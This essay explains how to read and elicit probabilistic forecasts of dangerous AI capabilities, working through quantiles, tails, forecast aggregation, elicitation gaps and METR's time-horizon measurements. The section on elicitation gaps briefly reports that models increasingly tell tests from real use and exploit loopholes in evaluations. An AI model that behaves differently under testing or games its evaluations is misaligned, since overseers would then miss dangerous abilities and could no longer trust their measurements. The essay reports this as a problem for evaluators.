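# Judging forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities by their full range of outcomes, not their central estimate

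## What a capability forecast says, and what a single number leaves out

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by some future date. Developers, governments and independent researchers make such forecasts about many abilities, including some that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone produce a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research without human researchers. Readers usually see the forecast as a single number, such as the year an ability will probably arrive or the score next year's best model will probably get. The forecaster almost always thinks other outcomes are possible too. People who plan safeguards need to know how likely those outcomes are, especially those in which capability arrives much sooner, or goes much further, than that number indicates.

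### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Most of these forecasts start from dangerous capability evaluations, in which testers try to find out whether an AI model can do something that would help a person, or the model acting by itself, to cause serious harm. Methods vary. AI companies can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include sets of questions with known answers, longer practical tasks, red-teaming (testers attack the model or try to coax it into misbehaving) and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

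Three areas get most of the attention. Cyber evaluations test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Biological and chemical evaluations test whether it can supply the knowledge and practical help that someone would need to make a weapon. Evaluations of autonomous AI research test how much of the work of building better AI a model can do on its own, which matters partly because success there could speed up progress in the other two areas. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to work out how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

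Developers connect such tests to decisions through a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's biological threshold, which a model crosses if it enables a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it makes it easier to design new and far more damaging ones. The preliminary tests include accuracy on public biology question sets. Because accuracy doesn't directly measure what a person could achieve with the model, someone still has to judge which score corresponds to the threshold.

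### Measuring, forecasting and estimating harm

In public discussion, people often conflate three claims: what a model scores now, what future models will score, and what harm will follow. These claims rest on different evidence, and one can be wrong even if the others are right.

A model's current score is a measurement. It has errors, but testers can run the test again. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can interact directly with an existing model but have to infer the abilities of future models from the ones they have. A capability forecast is an inference of this kind. An estimate of harm also has to account for whether someone wants to do the damage and can get access to the model, whether the safeguards fail, and whether the steps that the model cannot help with succeed.

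Companies that sign the *Code of Practice* commit separately to evaluating their models, estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. The companies define these tiers mainly by capability. They may give their timelines as "time ranges or probability distributions" but don't have to use either. They do have to justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

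One document can contain all three statements, which is probably why readers mix them up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) begin *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with a measurement, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising. They then forecast a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Turning to harm, they argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend, and that using one with the wrong goals to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. A reader could accept METR's measurement and reject the forecast, or accept both and think the alignment problem is easier than Lifland and colleagues do.

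Harm is also hard to infer from a score because scores have no natural unit. A small rise in a score can go with a large rise in real ability, or the reverse. Gregory Lewis (2026), in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative and further improvement matters much less. Lewis accepts that scores roughly rank models, but the ranking doesn't show how much better one model is than another. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a score will rise from 40% to 60% may still have little idea what that change would allow an attacker to do.

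Decision-makers sometimes have to act before anyone has a good estimate of harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards without having found that the models would lead to an attack.

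### The terms, with one forecast as the example

Many forecasts of AI ability now use the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the horizon from a curve of success against task length, using tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three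 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the prediction as three numbers, about 15, 24 and 40 hours, which are enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary.

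The 24 hours is Cotra's median, meaning that Cotra thought the outcome was as likely to be above it as below. Quoted alone, it is a *point estimate*, a forecast given as a single number. A *distribution* is a forecast that assigns a probability to every possible outcome, from no progress to thousands of hours. A *quantile* is the value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. Cotra's 15 hours is the 20th percentile and the 40 hours is the 80th, so Cotra gave a 20% chance to an outcome below 15 hours and an 80% chance to one below 40.

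Those two quantiles also mark the ends of a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the future outcome with a stated probability, here 15 to 40 hours with 60% probability. The *tails* are the outcomes far from the centre, and the upper tail is where capability turns out much higher than expected. Cotra gives a 20% chance of an outcome above 40 hours, but the three numbers don't show how that probability is spread. Nearly all of it could lie between 40 and 60 hours, or a good part of it could lie beyond 100.

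A *confidence interval* looks similar, but it expresses uncertainty about a quantity as it stands now. Cotra reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 66 reflects how imprecisely the test measured an existing model, partly because the test contained few very long tasks. It is not a prediction that a later model will reach 66 hours. A forecast that starts from such a measurement still inherits its uncertainty, so treating the 12 hours as exact will make the forecast's range too narrow.

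Forecasts about dates use the same vocabulary. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some ability will arrive before 2029 and a 10% chance that it will arrive before 2027, the start of 2029 is the median date and the start of 2027 is the 10th percentile. The 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues give for arrival before 2028 is a range of probabilities, not a prediction interval for the date. It presumably spans the forecasters' different views.

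### Two forecasts with the same median

Suppose two forecasters predict the longest 50% time horizon that any public model will have on a fixed set of hacking tasks one year from now. Both give a median of 20 hours and use a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the outcome follows the ordinary bell curve. The outcome is then as likely to exceed 40 hours as to fall below 10 hours, which is often a sensible starting assumption for quantities that grow by multiplication.

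The two forecasts differ only in their spread, measured by the standard deviation of the logarithm, which is 0.6 for the first forecaster and 1.2 for the second. Each forecaster puts roughly two-thirds of the probability within one standard deviation of the centre. In hours, this is within a factor of 1.8 of the median for the first forecaster (11 to 36 hours) and within a factor of 3.3 for the second (6 to 66 hours).

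With median *m* and log standard deviation *σ*, the chance of exceeding *x* hours is

P(outcome > *x*) = 1 − Φ((ln *x* − ln *m*) / *σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below *z*. For 100 hours, ln 100 − ln 20 = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Dividing by 0.6 puts 100 hours 2.68 standard deviations above the first forecaster's median, which leaves a probability of about 0.4%. Dividing by 1.2 puts it only 1.34 standard deviations above the second forecaster's median, and the probability is about 9%.

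| | Log standard deviation 0.6 | Log standard deviation 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 80% prediction interval | 9 to 43 hours | 4 to 93 hours |
| 95th percentile | 54 hours | 144 hours |
| Chance of less than 5 hours | 1% | 12% |
| Chance of more than 100 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

Suppose a developer has set a capability threshold at 100 hours. Under the first forecast, the chance of crossing it within the year is about 1 in 270, and the developer might reasonably put off building the stronger safeguards. Under the second, the chance is about 1 in 11, roughly 25 times higher, which is hard to ignore if building them too late would do more harm than building them too early. Both forecasts have a median of 20 hours, so someone who reads only the median cannot tell which situation the developer is in.

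The narrower spread is realistic, since a lognormal curve through Cotra's three quantiles has a log standard deviation of about 0.6. But a wider distribution isn't necessarily better. The second forecaster also gives a 12% chance to a horizon below five hours, and if the evidence makes that outcome very unlikely, the forecast is vaguer than it needs to be.

The lognormal shape is an assumption. It treats a fivefold rise from the median and a fivefold fall as equally likely, but equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten. Fithian's fitted curve departs from a straight line mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, so the lognormal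 may introduce little error for horizons of many hours, though there are few very long tasks to judge by.

### Where the upper tail goes missing

Forecasters who leave the upper tail too thin have usually neglected one of two things: weak testing or a sudden jump.

Weak testing matters because a test only shows what the testers managed to get out of the model. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model did in testing and what it can do with better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training for a specific purpose) or more computing time. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in which GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded on 5% of the problems. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work, and it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and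 100% with several attempts. *Frontier Lag*, a May 2026 review of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites the evaluator Apollo Research for the more general observation that models which fail without tools or examples often succeed with better elicitation.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from this that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. The buffer-overflow case is old and probably extreme. They think later models may depend less on scaffolds because they are trained more for independent work, though they call this very uncertain. Better prompts would also solve only part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

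The effect of an elicitation gap on a forecast depends on what the forecaster is predicting. If testers under-elicit every model to the same degree, a forecast of future test scores can be quite accurate even though every estimate of real ability is too low. If someone then finds a better elicitation method, scores rise at once and the models appear to have suddenly improved.

Nobody can rule out real jumps in capability. Many safety plans rely on milder *precursor* abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and give developers time to react. Barnett and Thiergart object that a precursor may appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, or so shortly before it that the next scheduled test comes too late, and that a research breakthrough could skip the expected sequence. They argue that this could happen but don't estimate how often. Their argument still counts against a forecast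 that gives a jump almost no probability, unless the forecaster has a reason to think jumps are rare.

A trend line shows only what would happen if progress continued at its current rate. According to Cotra, time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Extending that rate for a year gives a single number, growth by a factor of a little under four. If the doubling time shortened to four months, the factor would be 8, and if it lengthened to a year, it would be 2. Bengio and colleagues consider three possibilities plausible up to 2030: progress could continue at its current rate, accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research, or slow down because of shortages such as data or energy.

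Outcomes can also fall short of a forecast, partly because of how capabilities are tested. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when graded on the overall quality of their work instead of by automatic checks. A model may reach the predicted horizon on the test and still be less useful to an attacker than a reader of the forecast would expect. A forecaster who widens only the upper side of a distribution should explain why the lower side stays narrow.

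## Writing the question and obtaining a full distribution

A badly worded question can spoil the answers, so the person asking for a distribution first chooses a quantity that someone will be able to look up later, then settles who will measure it and under what conditions. The asker then collects quantiles from each forecaster, fits a curve to them, and combines the curves if several people answered.

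### Choosing a quantity that someone can look up

Most questions about AI capability ask for a benchmark score on a given date, the date when models first reach a given level, or a risk rating that a developer publishes.

Benchmark scores are the easiest to check, but many benchmarks have a maximum score. For its 2025 forecasting survey, the AI Digest asked its readers to predict the best score on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems built by METR. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a human expert baseline. When the research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results, it used the survey's background notes to estimate that the highest possible average was 1.82. Some respondents had forecast more than that, and judging by their written reasons, they probably hadn't considered the limit.

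The survey form could have stated the limit beside the answer box. Correcting the answers afterwards is a poor substitute, because lowering an impossible 2.5 to 1.82 makes the number possible but doesn't show what the respondent would have answered after seeing the limit.

A published risk rating is closer to what decision-makers care about, but the developer controls it. The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question could not resolve either way. Ratings and self-reported scores also depend on what a company is willing to disclose. Epoch AI found that many forecasters who explained their predictions for Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, expected developers to avoid reporting high scores because these would draw scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly about what developers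 would disclose.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specifies sources and conditions more carefully than most surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds, which included 339 experts, 60 forecasters with excellent records ("superforecasters") and about 1,400 members of the public. One question was about the highest accuracy any AI model would have reached on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. It names Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, as the source and covers only the three tiers of problems that existed in April 2025. If Epoch AI changes those problems, the institute will try to commission a test on the original set. If a model has trained on the problems, the institute may adjust or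 reject its score.

This still leaves the number of attempts and the computing budget to whoever runs the test. Such conditions can matter a great deal, as the number of attempts did in Barnett and Thiergart's buffer-overflow example. The AI Digest's RE-Bench question resolved at 1.13, Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better if someone had tested them. The recorded result for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, so a narrow forecast interval could have contained only one of the two figures. A good question therefore also specifies which models count, how many attempts they get, and what happens if someone later revises the result.

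### Fixed probabilities or fixed values

A questioner can ask for a distribution by fixing the probabilities and asking for values ("What score is the result 95% likely to fall below?"), which yields quantiles, or by fixing the values and asking for probabilities ("What is the chance that the score exceeds 80%?"). Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, used both in a quiz of about 30 questions. Readers answered half of the questions, which were yes/no, with a probability, and the other half with a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

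Asking for values lets respondents choose the scale. Someone who expects a horizon of 500 hours can say so, whereas a list of levels ending at 100 hours suggests that higher values are far-fetched and collects no detail about them. Five quantiles (the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles) are a reasonable minimum, since the outer two show where the respondent thinks the tails begin. But many people find the task unnatural, and some give contradictory answers, such as a 25th percentile above the median. Murphy and colleagues discard such answers.

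Asking for probabilities works better when a decision depends on one level. A developer with a capability threshold at 100 hours wants the chance of crossing it, and asking for that directly is safer than reading it off a curve fitted to other answers. Probabilities also suit risk ratings, which have only a few levels. It is probably best to ask for the quantiles first, so that the threshold doesn't influence them, and then for the probability at the threshold. If the two disagree, the respondent should reconsider both.

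Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a less common method. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and then how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The method's designers think that letting experts set their own confidence level reduces bias. But an expert who answers "10 to 60 hours, 70% confident" leaves a 30% probability outside the range, and someone still has to decide how much of it lies above 60 hours.

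Date questions and level questions are two views of the same belief. Let *H*(*t*) be the longest time horizon that any model has reached by date *t*. A record can't fall, so

P(models reach *L* hours by date *t*) = P(*H*(*t*) ≥ *L*)

A forecaster whose 90th percentile for the end of 2026 is 8 hours must also give a 10% chance to models reaching 8 hours by then. The questioner can check for consistency by asking both for the horizon at a given date and for the date of a given horizon, and published medians suggest that this is worth doing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and would reach 8 hours in 2030. The rise to 3.4 hours is about 1.2 doublings in eight months, and the rise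 from there to 8 hours is about the same number of doublings in three to four years. Experts may have expected progress to slow that sharply, and the two medians can come from different people. People may also forecast slower progress when asked for a year than when asked for a horizon.

When an event may never happen, the later quantiles of its date don't exist. The institute therefore split its question about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. Experts first gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists (median 80%), then the year, assuming it happens (median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065). An expert who gave these median and quartile answers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. That expert's overall median would fall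 between 2050 and 2065, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is.

### From quantiles to a curve

*Quantile Gaussian process matching* (2025) points out that a few quantiles are less informative than a full distribution. LEAP typically collects only the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The usual remedy is to pick a family of curves and find the one closest to the answers. Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution if the outcome has a minimum and a maximum, like a percentage, and a gamma distribution if it has only one of these.

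They warn that the results might be less reliable in the tails. A small calculation shows how much can depend on the family of curves chosen. Suppose a forecaster's quartiles for a time horizon are 9, 15 and 25 hours. A lognormal curve fits these exactly, and so does a curve in which the logarithm of the horizon follows Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, a bell shape with heavier tails than the normal. The best-fitting gamma curve comes within half an hour of all three quartiles.

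| Curve fitted to quartiles of 9, 15 and 25 hours | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 75 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 44 hours | 0.3% |
| Lognormal | 52 hours | 1.7% |
| Student's *t* on the logarithm | 72 hours | 4.8% |

The forecaster's answers fit every row equally well, but the chance of a very high outcome varies across the rows by a factor of about 16. Asking for the 95th percentile as well would remove most of this ambiguity. A forecast that gives only quartiles, as LEAP's do, is therefore poor evidence about extreme outcomes, however good the experts are.

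Epidemiologists ask for more quantiles. The COVID-19 forecasts in NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts* have 23, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. Most of those forecasts come from computer models, so respondent fatigue is rarely a constraint. LEAP's experts were already spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so it is more realistic to ask them for a couple of extra quantiles on the questions where the tail matters.

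### Combining several forecasters

Suppose two experts forecast next year's best score on a hacking benchmark. Expert A's forecast has a median of 40% and a 90% prediction interval of 30% to 50%. Expert B's has a median of 70% and a 90% interval of 60% to 80%. Both forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

The 30-point gap between the medians measures how much the experts disagree, but it does not measure how unsure either one is. If both had given a median of 55% with an interval of 25% to 85%, the gap would be zero even though both were very uncertain. Reporting the spread of medians as "the experts' uncertainty" leaves out the uncertainty within each forecast.

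One way to combine the two forecasts is to average the two experts' probabilities that the score will exceed each possible value. The result, called a mixture, has two humps and a 90% interval of about 32% to 78%. The other way is to average the quantiles, pairing the two 5th percentiles, the two medians, and so on. This gives a single hump centred on 55%, with a 90% interval of 45% to 65%.

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles matters most in the tails. Expert B gives about a 21% chance of a score above 75%, and Expert A gives almost none. Averaging their probabilities gives about 10%, half of B's figure, while averaging their quantiles gives about 0.05%. Averaging quantiles also puts 59% of the probability on scores between 50% and 60%, a range to which each expert gave only 5%.

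This example is too extreme to settle the case for averaging probabilities. When experts see much the same evidence and differ mainly through noise, averaging their probabilities counts the noise as real uncertainty. Yu, Taylor and Meng note in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that averaging probabilities can produce distributions that are too wide, and results from different applications are mixed. For a safety threshold, where missing a tail may be worse than exaggerating one, averaging probabilities is the more cautious default. It makes particular sense when experts disagree about how AI progress works, because one of them may be right.

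LEAP averages probabilities, weighting respondents so that the panel resembles the population of experts it invited. Murphy and colleagues then divide the variance of the mixture into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

In the two-expert example, the experts' own uncertainty contributes about 37 and their disagreement 225, so disagreement accounts for 86% of the total. Across the LEAP questions that collected quantiles, disagreement accounted for 51% and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%.

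LEAP's question about the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 produced three ranges that are easy to confuse. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own quartiles were 9% and 28%. The middle half of the mixture of the experts' distributions ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, and only this range includes both disagreement and individual uncertainty. The finding that 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by 2030, meaning a score of at least 90%, is also easy to misread. These were the experts whose median was at least 90%. An expert with a median of 85% might well give saturation a 40% chance and would still count among the other 77%.

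Comparing forecasts can also reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose half of the people who take a quiz like Carlini's give 90% ranges of 20–40 for some quantity and the other half give 60–80. No outcome lies in both ranges, so at most half of the people can be right. In general, the highest possible coverage is the largest share of ranges that contain the same value. If that share stays far below 90% on question after question, the group is overconfident whatever the outcomes are. The check doesn't identify which members are overconfident, and a group whose ranges all overlap can still be wrong together.

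In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) argues for wide margins of error because no known physical law limits language models, but a shortage of money or data, or some unforeseen obstacle, could still stop their progress. Carlini would not be surprised if models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways, but does not consider either extreme likely. This is a sensible starting point, but one reader could take "not likely" to mean 2% and another 20%, so a questioner should press for numbers.

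### When respondents answer a different question

In its first round, LEAP described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A blogger who writes as titotal pointed out that a forecast share of votes is not a probability. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that 90% of the panel would vote "rapid" if it happened and 20% would do so if it didn't. The average share this expert should expect is

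0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

LEAP scores single-number answers by squared error, which makes 36% the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median share, 20%. An expert could therefore reasonably give either answer from the same beliefs, depending on the scoring rule, and neither is the 23% chance that readers wanted to know.

Nobody can calculate the right figure from the responses, because nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages and didn't repeat the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so forecasts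 can only be scored against a vote. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, which titotal accepted as fair.

The defence justifies including a question about the vote, but it is a weak reason to leave out the direct question. titotal recommends asking for both the probability of each scenario, which nobody may ever be able to score, and the probability that the scenario wins the most votes, which the institute can score. In its 2026 question about general intelligence, the institute at least asks for a probability (that more than half the panel will agree), but the answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

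Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no option that matched their view, so the three answers did not cover the whole distribution.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can produce hundreds of distributions in an afternoon. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether the models' ranges contain the true value as often as stated. They asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The models could search articles published up to August 2025, and the outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026.

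No model's coverage (the share of outcomes that fell inside its intervals) reached 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 79.1% and DeepSeek v3.2 worst with 61.5%, so outcomes fell outside the intervals between two and four times as often as they should have. The models tended to give wider intervals where their estimates were further off, but not wide enough. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value lay between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. Few of the questions concerned AI capabilities. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, so today's models may well have narrowed the gap, but anyone who uses a model's intervals should still first measure its coverage on questions with known answers.

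Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with human ones on a question much closer to dangerous capabilities. They modelled the yearly damage from a type of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses by attackers using AI. For AI systems able to solve progressively harder benchmark tasks, nine cybersecurity experts estimated factors such as the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage per attack. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different cybersecurity experts, estimated the same factors. Murray and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and combined them by averaging probabilities. In each simulated draw, they took every factor from the same expert, so that an expert who was pessimistic about one factor could also be pessimistic about the rest.

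The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Their distribution was also much more skewed, with a mean above the 75th percentile, which is a sign of a heavy upper tail. The simulated experts were less uncertain, especially about the most capable AI systems, for which people setting thresholds most need to know the upper tail.

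A thin tail can even change the sign of a result. In some of the other attack scenarios, which only the simulated experts estimated, access to AI appeared to *reduce* expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's prediction that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the model had also been given wide, lopsided ranges for attacks without AI and had replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones. When a few very damaging attacks account for much of the average, cutting off the tail lowers the average.

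This doesn't prove that the human experts were right. They were a convenience sample of nine, one of them gave a figure that was one-third of the no-AI baseline, and there are no recorded outcomes to check either group against. The experts' estimates of quantities also differed more from one another as the benchmark tasks got harder. That may reflect real uncertainty about what such abilities would mean for attackers, or only that quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

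## Putting uncertainty on what models can do now

Any error in a forecast's starting measurement carries through to its later values. If capability keeps doubling and the forecast starts at half the true level, every later value will also be half what it should be, and the predicted date for reaching any given level will be one doubling time too late. The starting value therefore needs its own distribution. METR's time horizons are a good example to learn from because METR publishes its data and code, and several outsiders have reanalysed them.

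### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Some take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, and others take hours, such as speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. The suite later grew to 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks.

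METR measures how long a task is by paying skilled professionals to attempt it, timing them, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Fithian reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

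An AI agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, a pass means reaching a level that represents human performance. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of one half. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives each task in a large family less weight, so that twenty near-copies don't count as twenty separate tests.

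The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply roughly *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With those values, the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour task.

METR gets the confidence interval from a *bootstrap*, a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data. METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear two or three times and others not at all. It then redraws the tasks within each family and the runs within each task, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons, and it shows roughly how far the estimate might have moved if METR had written different tasks of the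 same kind.

The number of tasks matters much more here than the number of runs. Fithian calculates that if runs of the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all fails. In fact, 83% are. A model that has failed a task five times will probably fail it a sixth time, so another run adds little information.

The errors in the models' estimated horizons are also correlated. If the suite contains unusually easy four-hour tasks, every model's estimated horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. But a forecaster who wants to know when models will reach 100 hours needs to know both the growth rate and the current horizon.

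### Why the intervals widen as models improve

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A co-author of the original paper admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, in a note METR published on the paper's limits. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

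Earlier models had error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, so the upper limit was about four times the lower one. For Opus 4.5 the upper limit is 11 times the lower, and for Opus 4.6 it is 12 times. Most of the extra width is above the estimate. For Opus 4.6, the lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.3, and the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate.

The cause is a shortage of tasks that the model fails. A test locates the 50% crossing well when it contains many tasks that the model usually passes and many that it usually fails. According to Cotra, the suite had only 19 tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. No task was longer than 30 hours. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends on a few failures, and when a bootstrap sample leaves most of them out, the fitted curve can cross 50% well beyond the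 longest task. The 66-hour limit is more than twice the length of any task in the test, so it depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on Opus 4.6's results.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of expert work and easily cost a million dollars. METR had already described tests for stronger models as a priority in January, when it announced the suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Nearly ten months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

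### What the published interval leaves out

The bootstrap measures uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source. It holds almost everything else fixed, including the recorded task lengths and the shape of the curve. In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure, a term that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results for recent models.

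| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different plausible curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to twice as long |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | Usually shorter |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter | Little change |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | About 30% shorter (possibly 0–60%) | About 20% longer (possibly 0–50%) |

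The curve matters because it lets a few failures on very easy tasks change the 50% horizon. A steep logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a one-minute task, but models do occasionally fail such tasks. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. METR showed this by replacing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

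Opus 4.6 did worse on the private tasks than on the public ones mainly because of four public machine-learning problems, which it solved between 86% and 100% of the time. Opus 4.5 had solved them between 0% and 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR suspects the gap simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the overall result.

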